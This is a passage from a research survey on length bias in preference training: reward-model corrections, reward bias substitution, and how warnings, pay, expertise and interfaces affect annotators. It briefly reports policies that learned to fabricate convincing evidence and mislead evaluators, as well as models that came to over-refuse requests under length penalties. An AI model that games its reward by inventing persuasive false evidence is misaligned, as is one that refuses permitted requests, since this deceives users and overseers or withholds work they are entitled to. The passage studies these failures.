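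The trained policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence, including quotations and statistics. In the flag example, the equivalent would be a fabricated extract from a parliamentary debate supporting 1 July 1967. The wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed.

However, the story task made honest answers unusually difficult. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to 482, so the policy often couldn't have known the right answer. The reward models scored its arguments without seeing the story, so a persuasive argument was the best way to earn a high reward. When other researchers gave the policy and the general reward model the full stories, accuracy rose to about 70% as the reward increased. They had also switched to a newer model that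 reasoned before answering, and they didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it isn't clear how many people the corrected policy would have misled. The programming result is less open to this objection, although the training code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies on a reward for actual correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The deception in the main experiment therefore depended on a reward that didn't distinguish correct answers from convincing ones. A chat reward model has much the same limitation when it scores a historical date without checking it against a source.

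## Corrections made after the labels are collected

Developers who already have a set of labels can still reduce the influence of length by changing the reward, the pairs used to train the reward model, or the scores used to evaluate the finished policy. These corrections don't require anyone to judge the responses again, and most of them make responses shorter. It is harder to show that they preserve quality, or that the policy doesn't learn to rely on another cue instead.

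### Subtracting a length penalty

The simplest correction takes a fixed amount off the reward for each unit of length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda L(y)$$

In the formula for how much training lengthens responses, the penalty λ reduces the slope w:

$$\Delta = \frac{(w-\lambda)s^2 + c}{\beta}$$

In the earlier example, the reward rises by 0.2 per 100 tokens, lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens and β is 0.1. If longer responses also tend to be more complete, so that c = 0.1, responses grow by 300 tokens without a penalty. A penalty of 0.2 cancels the length bias exactly and leaves 100 tokens of growth, which comes with better content. A penalty of 0.3 stops the growth, and 0.4 leaves responses 100 tokens shorter than before training. A developer who raises λ until responses stop growing will choose 0.3, which is too much. To choose 0.2, the developer would have to know how much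 of the growth is padding, which they can't learn from preference labels alone.

In practice, fixed penalties have had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues used one as a baseline with two language models, it changed the win rate at equal length by less than one point, raising it in two tests and lowering it in the other two. Park and colleagues built a penalty into DPO itself. Their responses became shorter, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in the implicit reward in 11 of 12 penalized settings, according to Lamparth and colleagues. In one setting, on Reddit summaries, the win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues described that drop as not significant, while Lamparth's group estimates that it is. Each setting was a single training run, so the disagreement is hard to settle. (GR3, described earlier, avoids a fixed charge per token by multiplying the reward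 by a discount.)

### Fitting a curve

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount for every extra token. But Zhao and colleagues found that the curve of reward against length flattens beyond about 100 tokens, so a penalty that suits short responses is too harsh on long ones. Their method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of this curve and then trains the reward model so that its scores no longer follow it.

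The first stage trains an ordinary reward model, bias included. In the second, a small network that receives only the length of each response learns to predict the reward model's scores. The third stage retrains the reward model with an extra term in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \left|\rho\big(r, f(L)\big)\right|$$

Here f(L) is the small network's prediction and ρ is its correlation with the reward across a batch of responses. The first term fits the reward model to the labels, and the second penalizes any part of the score that length alone could predict. Because the bias changes as the reward model learns, training alternates between the two networks, with eight steps for each.

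This table shows the results with Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates are against the policy before preference training, and are AlpacaEval's estimates of what they would be if responses were equally long. The average number of tokens per response is in brackets. ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen and colleagues, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, and discards the length output before training the policy.

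| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer response won | Accuracy when the shorter response won | Win rate, best of 8 | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% (148) | 58.6% (254) |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% (144) | 57.7% (227) |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% (115) | 58.9% (244) |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% (125) | 62.2% (174) |

FiMi-RM was seven points less accurate where people had chosen the longer response and nine points more accurate where they had chosen the shorter one. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points with this model and rose by 0.9 with Gemma2-9B. The DPO policy's responses were about a third shorter and won slightly more often, though differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

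If longer responses are better on average, a model with no length bias should be more accurate on pairs where the longer response is better, because those pairs tend to have wider quality margins and are easier to judge. Suppose quality differences are normally distributed and the longer response is better in 58% of pairs, the share in this test set. An unbiased model with 70% accuracy overall would then do about 3 points better when the longer response won. FiMi-RM's gap was 8 points with Qwen and 3 with Gemma, so by this rough standard it hasn't overcorrected.

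However, the extra term doesn't distinguish between length that helps and length that doesn't. Zhao's group acknowledges that the true correlation between preference and length may not be zero.

### Training on pairs that separate content from length

Developers can leave the loss unchanged and add training pairs in which longer responses have no advantage. Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated a feature in rejected responses, while Kim and colleagues varied length and content separately.

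They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini write about 19 variants per pair. Some variants changed only the length, while others kept the length but made the content worse, for example by removing details or replacing facts. They then discarded the original labels and had a reward model choose between the responses. Its choices showed length bias in 47% of cases under the preference-flip test described earlier.

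When shortening a long response A made the reward model prefer the other response, B, Kim and colleagues added a training pair in which B is preferred to the shortened A. They also added pairs in which A is preferred to an equally long version of A with worse content. This produced about 412,000 new pairs without further human judgments.

A policy trained against the corrected reward model won 37.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons after adjusting for length, up from 19.0%. Its responses were just over half as long. Without the length adjustment, its win rate rose only from 28.5% to 32.6%.

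The reward model's own scores are less impressive. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 49% on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, and from 48.6% to 50.6% on RewardBench. Random guessing would score 50% on both tests. Accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions fell from 72% to 49%. On the harder RewardBench2, factuality improved from 36% to 46%, but mathematics fell from 35% to 24%. Training seems to have removed the preference for length without adding much general ability to judge quality. The policy may have improved mainly because the old reward model was training it toward worse responses.

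### Teaching the reward model to follow length instructions

None of these methods helps a reward model recognize when a user wants a particular length. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reward models hardly used the prompt. Replacing every prompt with "empty prompt" left one model's accuracy at 64%, and across the models tested the choice stayed the same in more than 85% of pairs. When one of two responses broke an explicit word limit, the models picked the one that followed it only about half the time.

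The obvious remedy is to add a word limit to the prompt and train the reward model to prefer the response that meets it. Reward models learned this quickly, but they became worse at judging content. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the response the same and change the prompt. Their method, Rc-BT, uses two comparisons for each original pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x_1, y_w)\big) - \alpha \log\sigma\big(r(x_2, y_l) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

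Here y_w is the response the annotator chose, and y_l is the one they rejected. The prompt x₁ is the original prompt with an added length instruction that y_w breaks, and x₂ is the original prompt with one that y_l meets. The constant α balances the two terms.

In the flag example, suppose the annotator chose the 54-word response. Adding "in 20 words or fewer" to the question gives both new prompts. The long response should score lower with the limit than without it, and the seven-word response should score higher. Each comparison has the same response on both sides, so neither side can score higher by being longer.

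Cai and colleagues report that the method improved both judgments of quality and compliance with length instructions, and that it also works with DPO. The additional labels take almost no effort to produce, because a program can count words. But the response's accuracy is also the same on both sides of each comparison. A 54-word answer with the wrong date breaks the 20-word limit just as a correct one would, so these comparisons can't train the reward model to prefer the correct date.

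### Adjusting evaluation scores

The equal-length win rates quoted here come from the regression that Dubois and colleagues added to AlpacaEval in 2024. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, the adjustment raised the benchmark's agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chatbot Arena's style control uses the same idea.

Agreement with Arena doesn't prove that the bias is gone, because Arena's voters also gave some weight to length. The adjustment is also incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which one model was told to write at different lengths, and its adjusted win rate still varied between 23% and 29%. A method that halves response length could therefore gain or lose a few points for that reason alone. A better leaderboard also doesn't change the models on it unless developers use it to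 choose between them.

### Prompts that call for a longer answer

Bu and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Lamparth and colleagues, provide the most direct evidence that a correction can go too far. Bu and colleagues tested ODIN and a simpler method, balancing, which evens out the training data so that longer responses don't win more often than shorter ones. Both methods reduced the correlation between reward and length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer response because the task called for it.

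Balancing lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. The policy trained on the balanced data wrote 125 tokens on average, down from 198 before training. GPT-4o preferred this policy in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected policy in 45%, and the rest were ties. Singhal and colleagues had earlier seen a larger drop from balancing, with their reward model's accuracy on WebGPT falling from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

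Bu and colleagues instead keep ODIN's separate length score and train the model to weight it according to the prompt. The model can then reward length on an essay question but not on a question about a date. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy to the uncorrected one by 37% to 28%, and its responses were shorter (228 tokens against 261), though this result comes from a single run. The approach fits the definition of length bias better than removing all correlation with length, because it allows for prompts on which longer answers are more useful.

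### Reward bias substitution

A length correction can also change features that nobody meant to change. In the exact solution to the training objective, if length and another feature k are jointly normal and the rest of the reward is linear in such features, a penalty of λ changes the average of k by

$$\Delta_k = -\frac{\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,k)}{\beta}$$

Hedges such as "I'm not certain, but" add words, so confident responses tend to be shorter. Confidence therefore has a negative covariance with length, and the formula gives a positive change, which means the length penalty makes the policy more confident. This would happen even if the reward model's scores didn't depend on confidence, and many reward models score confident responses higher. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing one bias from a reward pushes training towards another and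 true quality doesn't improve.

They demonstrated it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and a reward model from the Skywork family. The penalized reward was

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where n_tok is the number of tokens. They trained the policy with GRPO for 600 steps at λ = 0, 4 and 8, four times each. They then tested it on two sets of 1,000 questions. One came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and the other from TriviaQA, where the model had to write its own answer and state how likely it was to be right. The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence was useless as a guide.

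| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the strongest penalty, responses were 17% shorter than without one. TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. MMLU scores didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without a penalty didn't cause the same harm, which suggests that the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model abandoned an answer when a user objected, showed no clear change.

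The loss of accuracy is better established than its cause. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from more wrong answers rather than higher confidence. The experiment doesn't show that a push towards confidence caused those errors. Lamparth's group didn't test whether the reward model favored confident responses more strongly under the penalty, or whether the policy declined to answer more often.

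The accuracy figure at λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%, and the differences at λ = 4 could be chance. The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Without the penalty, responses had barely grown, from 192 tokens to 204, perhaps because training capped them at 256. There was little inflation to correct, so the penalty pushed responses well below their original length. Milder penalties might do less harm, applied to policies whose responses had doubled in length.

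Other evidence makes the general problem plausible. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three other models and found that the models gradually came to refuse too many requests. Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the Skywork reward model from the experiment and found ten features that it rewarded but a stronger AI judge disfavored, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy no longer rewarded for length could still exploit these features.

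### Why a fixed test set can't detect substitution

Benchmarks such as RewardBench use a fixed set of responses collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every response.

Their proof uses a reward that sums three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and accuracy. Only accuracy matters to users, and the correction removes length. The three features are unrelated in the test set, but length may be correlated with the other two in the starting policy's own responses. The table adapts the proof to four starting policies, with β = 1. It shows changes relative to training on the uncorrected reward, measured in standard deviations.

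| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so their test scores are the same. Only the starting policy differs, and the test set contains none of its responses. Adding more examples or features to the test wouldn't help.

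The proof shows only that a fixed test can fail. Lamparth's group cites an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning. Such tests are therefore informative but not sufficient. The proof also assumes that the test responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, researchers can reweight them to estimate what training would produce, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely generates.

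Huang and colleagues (2025) correct for length by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracting it. In a re-test on AlpacaEval prompts, this cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But best-of-n selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and there the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Much of the original correlation presumably arose because some prompts, such as essay requests, attract both longer answers and higher scores. The correction lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others, by less than two points in each case.

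### The survey and the recommended checks

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the reviewers' own re-tests. One of those two, by Fein and colleagues, shares authors with the review. Its method, which removes a length direction from the reward model's activations, helped four reward models and hurt one.

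Another twelve works, including FiMi-RM, Rc-BT and the method by Kim and colleagues, found that the trained or selected responses improved but didn't measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the effect of the correction on the policy's quality. No work in the survey measured confidence in the policy's own responses. This gap in the evidence doesn't show that the methods fail, and some may have worked as intended.

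The recommended checks follow from the proof. Developers should use the corrected reward to train a policy briefly, or to select the best of several responses, and examine the outputs. They should repeat this with at least two starting policies from different model families, since the outcome can depend on the starting policy. For each policy, they should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and measure correctness with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. They should also report the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction, because rescaling them has the same effect as changing β.

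If quality falls, the next step is to apply only part of the correction, such as a penalty of 2 or 4 instead of 8. If a smaller penalty improves quality over no penalty, the full one was too strong. If none does, length was probably a useful indicator of quality. Even a correction that passes every check can still cause problems that the developers didn't measure, such as a rise in invented quotations.

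### Judgments that the labels don't contain

All of these methods work with labels that annotators have already given. If an annotator chose the long flag response without checking the date, they would have given the same label had the date been right. The label therefore contains no information about the date, and no calculation on it can reveal the error. After the reward for length is removed, the label still rewards the rest of the response, including the wrong date, 1 July 1967.

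A corrected reward model may still pick the right answer, because the language model it started from may have learned that the flag dates from 1965. Reducing the weight on length would then give that knowledge more influence. But the judgment would come from the model's earlier training, not the annotator, and would be least reliable on the obscure or recent facts for which developers most need human help.

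A rough calculation shows how much a perfect length correction could achieve. Consider pairs in which the short response is right and the long one is wrong. Suppose annotators check the facts in 20% of these pairs and always choose correctly when they do, but pick the longer response in 60% of the rest. Their labels are then right in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of pairs. Removing the length bias would raise this to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If annotators instead checked half the pairs and kept their bias in the other half, the labels would be right in 70% of pairs.

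## Warning, instructing and paying annotators

Developers who want annotators to check more facts without changing the task can warn them about errors, instruct them to be careful, pay them for accuracy or hire people who know the subject. Only hiring people who know the subject has been compared directly in preference labels. No published study seems to have tested whether warnings, instructions or bonuses reduce length bias in those labels. Most of the evidence comes from trivia statements, and the rest comes from product claims, political statements and other kinds of AI output.

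### Warnings

A warning is supposed to make people examine claims skeptically as they read, before accepting them. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, tested this on the illusory truth effect. Participants read 36 trivia claims, such as "The mouth of a sea urchin is on its top", and later judged those claims along with 36 new ones. Some participants learned before reading that half (or "some") of the claims were false. Others received this warning only before judging, or not at all. The delay between reading and judging was three to six days in the first experiment and 20 minutes in the other two.

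| Experiment | Warning | New claims judged true | Repeated claims judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (220 students) | None | 51% | 70% |
| 1 | Before reading | 51% | 60% |
| 2 (282 online workers) | None | 48% | 78% |
| 2 | Before judging only | 46% | 80% |
| 2 | Before reading and before judging | 53% | 65% |
| 3 (404 online workers) | Before judging only | 49% | 76% |
| 3 | Before reading and before judging | 50% | 61% |

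Across the experiments, the effect of repetition was d = 1.42 without a warning and 0.68 with a warning before reading. A warning given only before judging did not reduce the effect (d = 1.55). Jalbert and colleagues had expected this, because asking whether a claim is true already implies that it might be false. They also describe a 2017 study by Nadarevic and Aßfalg in which a late warning worked only when it explained the effect in detail and gave specific instructions for avoiding it.

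It is easy to warn annotators before they read the responses, since they see the guidelines first. But most already know that chatbots make mistakes, so a general warning may add little.

The warnings in these experiments made people more skeptical of repeated claims, but no better at telling true claims from false ones. If a warning makes an annotator doubt both responses equally, the choice between them stays the same. A warning can change the choice only if it reduces the weight the annotator gives to a cue such as repetition or length. These warnings reduced the weight people gave to repetition, but nobody seems to have tried the same with length.

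The surrounding text can influence belief even after a warning. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, participants found unfamiliar statements more credible among blatantly true statements than among blatantly false ones, with or without a warning. In the long flag response, the wrong date appears among several true details, so a warned annotator might still believe it.

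### Judging accuracy while reading

Asking people to rate the truth of a claim when they first see it should prompt them to use what they know. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) tested this with trivia, including falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard". Some participants first rated how interesting each claim was, while others rated how true it was. Everyone then judged the truth of the same claims and some new ones.

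In the third experiment, 68 students also took a test showing which answers they knew. When they knew the right answer, repeating a falsehood raised their belief in it by 0.29 on a six-point scale if they had first rated how interesting it was. If they had first rated its truth, repetition lowered their belief by 0.12, which could be chance. When they didn't know the answer, repetition raised belief by about 0.15 whichever rating they had made first. In a fourth experiment, rating truth first again helped only when students knew the answer, this time after a two-day delay.

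A study of advertising found that judging accuracy can also remove the effect when people have no relevant facts to recall. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, showed people 60 statements about invented brands, labeled as advertising, as scientific studies or not at all. In one experiment, 527 people only read the statements, and later rated them as more true than new ones. In another, 519 people rated the truth of each statement as they read it, and later rated old and new statements as about equally true. Because the two instructions were tested in separate experiments, the comparison is weaker than if people had been randomly assigned to them.

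Since the brands didn't exist, participants couldn't have known whether the claims about them were true. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their first judgment of a claim and rely on it instead of on how easy the claim is to process. In an earlier study they cite, the effect of repetition returned after a week, perhaps because people had forgotten their first judgments.

Under either explanation, annotators would probably benefit little. They usually judge a response the first time they read it, so they have no earlier verdict to remember. Recalling relevant facts helps only those who know the subject, and others would have to look the facts up.

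Asking for accuracy doesn't ensure that people look anything up. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the annotators who marked errors missed most of the factual ones, although they were told to use Wikipedia or Google. *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022) compared 200 crowdworkers' ratings of political statements with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. On a scale from −1 (false) to 1 (true), the crowdworkers overestimated truthfulness by 0.32 on average. More confident workers tended to make larger errors.

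The most encouraging evidence on AI responses also comes from Hosking and colleagues. In their study, the annotators who marked errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. But these annotators had to answer ten specific questions, which is a bigger change than adding a sentence about accuracy to the guidelines.

### Motivation and capacity

Careful judgment requires both motivation and enough free attention. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) varied the two separately while 113 students judged the truth of trivia, some of which they had heard before. Half the students were told to judge carefully, and the other half to give their first intuition. Half the students also had to keep a string of eight characters in mind as they judged.

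Students told to judge carefully, with nothing to memorize, called repeated statements true 25 percentage points more often than new ones. In the other three groups, the gap was 34 to 40 points. So instructions to be careful reduced the effect only when people could give the task their full attention, and even then most of it remained. The study didn't record whether the judgments were correct, so it doesn't show whether the careful students were more accurate.

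A second experiment, with 62 women, used color contrast instead of repetition. The three groups that lacked motivation or capacity tended to believe easy-to-read statements more (d = 0.53). The careful group with nothing to memorize believed them less (d = 0.74). Garcia-Marques and colleagues think these participants noticed that the colors could bias them and overcorrected. The result only weakly suggests that overcorrection happens, because each group had about 15 people and the color-contrast effect later failed to replicate.

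Being careful also took longer. The careful participants with nothing to memorize took 10.6 seconds per statement, while the other groups took between 5.1 and 8.9. Annotators who are paid per comparison earn half as much per hour if they spend twice as long on each one, so following an instruction to be careful lowers their hourly pay. Paying by the hour, as OpenAI did for WebGPT, avoids this problem, though it doesn't reward accuracy either.

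### Pay and workload

*Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2021) tested bonuses for correct answers, which should give people a reason to think harder. In the experiment, 321 people judged 120 trivia statements. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, for a possible bonus of €12. A second group could earn half as much, and a third received no bonus.

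The bonuses made people spend 4.2 to 4.3 seconds on each statement instead of 3.8. Repetition still raised the share of statements they called true by 12 points, compared with 13 points without a bonus. Accuracy stayed between 51% and 53% in all three groups. The participants knew little about these topics and couldn't look anything up, so extra effort was unlikely to make them more accurate. But annotators can search the web, and a bonus might persuade them to do it.

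The experiment closest to annotation is by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and asked whether the figure was correct. In fact, the researchers had chosen the figures by hand and had modeled the mistakes on real AI errors. Participants checked ten tables, of which the last seven counted towards their results. The experiment randomly varied three conditions:

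| Condition | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Participants had to enter the right value whenever they called a figure wrong | They called fewer figures wrong |
| The first three figures were all correct or all wrong | No clear effect |
| The most accurate 10% earned a bonus of £0.75 | No clear effect |

People who had to supply corrections missed more of the real errors but rejected fewer correct figures. The extra work pushed them towards the easier answer, which was to accept the figure. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw comparison (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for personal characteristics and time spent.

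The same could happen in preference annotation if guidelines ask for a source only when an annotator reports a factual error. Annotators might then leave more errors unreported, including those in polished responses. Requiring a justification for every choice, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, doesn't make one answer easier than the other. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find errors and another correct them.

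The result for the first three figures suggests that a run of obvious errors at the start won't keep annotators alert. Training that shows people which errors they missed could work better, but the experiment didn't test it.

The lack of an effect from the bonus is less informative because the bonus was so small. With a one-in-ten chance of winning £0.75, the average participant could expect 7.5 pence on top of a £1.95 fee, or less than 4% extra. A larger bonus, or one for every correct answer, might do more. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, people also earned more for judging AI answers correctly and still approved many wrong ones, but the experiments had no comparison group without the incentive.

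Participants also could not catch some errors through effort alone. They caught 82% of the figures with altered digits but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, which they could spot only by understanding the rules.

### Choosing less susceptible annotators

In the same experiment, people with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors. More skeptical people were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Developers could recruit skeptics, but the link between skepticism and accuracy was only a correlation, and the task was to accept or reject a single figure. When comparing two responses, someone who distrusts AI in general may distrust both equally.

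Developers could also try to screen out people who are easily swayed by cues, but for repetition, at least, the usual tests are too unreliable. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, measured the illusory truth effect twice in 166 people, about a week apart, and found that a person's first score was a poor predictor of the second.

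A direct test of length bias would need a lot of data on each annotator. A short test could identify someone who nearly always picks the longer response, but not someone who favors it by a few percentage points.

### Guidelines about length

Some published guidelines discourage annotators from rewarding length. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT described a helpful response as one that isn't overly long or rambling and doesn't repeat information from the question. The instructions for its earlier summarization project listed conciseness among the qualities of a good summary, along with accuracy and capturing the essence of the post.

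Neither project reported testing whether annotators followed the advice on length. Annotators in the summarization project still tended to prefer longer summaries, so the instructions evidently didn't remove the preference, although some of it may have been a reasonable preference for coverage. Without a comparison group that didn't receive the instructions, we can't tell whether they reduced it. Both projects reported how often annotators agreed, but this doesn't show that they followed the advice, because annotators who all ignored it would also agree.

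A proper test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly give half of the annotators a guideline about length and have everyone judge counterfactual pairs, in which the two versions differ only by added filler. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 55% to 50% in how often annotators choose the padded version, they would need about 1,560 independent judgments per group. At a dollar per judgment, the two groups would cost roughly $3,100 in total. The test should also include pairs in which the longer version adds something useful, because a guideline could make annotators reject useful additions as well as filler.

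The second set of annotators in the earlier example shows how this could happen. They favored length and hardly cared whether the extra words were useful. The table estimates what they would choose if a guideline changed only the weight they gave to length. In the table, the longer response is the right choice when it adds a useful fact, and the shorter one is right when the extra words are filler.

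| Annotators | Right choices, useful fact (of 600) | Right choices, filler (of 400) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second set, no guideline | 380 | 160 | 540 |
| Second set, length bias exactly removed | 321 | 200 | 521 |
| Second set, overcorrected (length weight of −0.2) | 291 | 220 | 511 |
| First set, who attend to content | 420 | 200 | 620 |

If the guideline removes the length bias exactly, these annotators become slightly less accurate overall, because length was a valid cue in this batch and they have no better one to replace it. If they overcorrect, they usually choose the shorter response even when the longer one contains a useful fact. A reward model trained on their labels would then learn to penalize answers that needed to be long. The guideline would help in a batch where the extra length was more often filler than useful facts.

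Annotators can easily overcorrect for length because they can't feel how much it influences them. Someone who knows they favor long answers can't tell whether the bias is two percentage points or twenty, and may mark down anything that looks long. Asking annotators whether the extra material helps the user is safer than telling them to ignore length, but it takes them more work.

### Expert annotators

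Experts should rely less on length because they can judge the content. In the persuasion experiment by Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, longer arguments were more persuasive only to students who could recall the least about the topic, although the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. The direct evidence from preference labels is modest. In MultiPref, experts chose the more verbose response only about three percentage points less often than non-experts, and expertise wasn't randomly assigned.

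Students tested by Brashier and colleagues believed repeated falsehoods more even when they knew the right answer, unless they had judged the truth of each claim from the start. This suggests that people don't always use what they know, and that instructions to judge accuracy would help experts more than other annotators. Nobody seems to have tested such instructions with experts rating AI responses.

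Experts are expensive, and Draws and colleagues note that expert assessments are slow to gather. Suppose that a specialist earns £56 an hour and spends ten minutes on a comparison, about the average for WebGPT. That label costs about £9.30, which would buy 31 judgments at the £0.30 per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid. For the flag question, the 31 judgments could still be worse value. If each annotator independently has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong about 87% of the time, whereas one specialist who checks the date will nearly always be right. On a question of taste, where knowledge matters less, the 31 judgments would probably be more useful.

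Paying for experts doesn't guarantee that they will have enough attention for the task. In the experiment by Garcia-Marques and colleagues, having to remember eight characters cancelled the benefit of careful instructions. Specialists who judge long responses for hours may face a similar limit and then rely on length as other annotators do. Developers could keep experts' sessions short and send them only the pairs that require specialist knowledge, though someone would first have to identify those pairs.

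## Changing what annotators see and are asked

Annotators who are given warnings or bonuses still have to read two long texts and give one verdict. Developers can also change this task, for example by splitting responses into single claims, supplying search results or asking about accuracy separately. Several of these changes make judgments more accurate or more consistent. But only one study, on separate ratings, comes close to testing whether such a change makes annotators rely less on length, and its result for crowdworkers is discouraging.

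### Splitting responses into claims

DxHF, Shi and colleagues' interface, relies on the idea that people answer a hard question better after breaking it into easier ones. GPT-4 splits each response into claims of one piece of information each. Another model scores each claim's relevance to the conversation from 0 to 1, and the interface shows less relevant claims in paler gray. It also draws lines between similar claims in the two responses and labels each line with a keyword. The full responses stay available, and annotators open the claim lists with a button.

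In the flag example, DxHF would probably link the claim that gives 1965 to the one that gives 1967. An annotator who might otherwise have missed the date would see that the responses contradict each other. The interface wouldn't show which date is right, but the annotator would know what to look up.

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 people, who each judged five pairs in an ordinary interface and five in DxHF. The pairs came from Anthropic's public dataset of conversations, and a judgment counted as accurate if it matched the dataset's label. Accuracy was 61.6% with the ordinary interface and 66.3% with DxHF (p = 0.03). The gain was 4.7 points overall and 6.4 points among the 138 participants who were less than fully certain. Judgments took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF, which would cost about 6 pence each at the study's rate of pay.

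The main problem is how accuracy was measured. The dataset's labels are earlier crowdworkers' choices, so the gain means that people using DxHF agreed with those crowdworkers more often. If the crowdworkers had favored length, an annotator who resisted that bias would have scored as less accurate. Shi and colleagues also excluded pairs whose responses differed by more than 30 words, to limit the effect of people's preference for verbose answers. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the study can't show whether DxHF reduces length bias.

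The study also used only ten pairs. The gain amounts to about 38 of 800 judgments, so one or two pairs could account for much of it. A follow-up with 36 people tested DxHF with and without some of its features. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63.0% without the gray shading. With 108 judgments per version, the full interface had one more correct judgment than the version without links and four more than the version without shading.

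Splitting responses into claims could strengthen length bias, because a longer response produces a longer list. Before the user study, Shi and colleagues simulated annotators who scored each claim for helpfulness. They describe a response's score as an average, but their formula adds up the claims' scores, so every extra helpful claim raises the total. An annotator who judges responses by the lengths of their lists would make the same mistake.

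One participant warned that with DxHF "you do not read the text as a whole", and Shi and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit judgments of coherence, tone or style. Annotators also depend on GPT-4 to represent claims accurately. If it dropped the word "probably" from a claim, they would see a confident statement that wasn't in the response.

### Rating accuracy separately

Asking annotators to judge accuracy separately should stop a polished style from making up for a wrong fact. Wu and Aji (2023) tested this in *Style Over Substance* with answers to 40 general questions. GPT-4 wrote 12 answers to each question, each about 50 or 100 words long and either correct or deliberately flawed. Crowdworkers, experts and GPT-4 compared the answers, first giving one overall verdict and then separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language.

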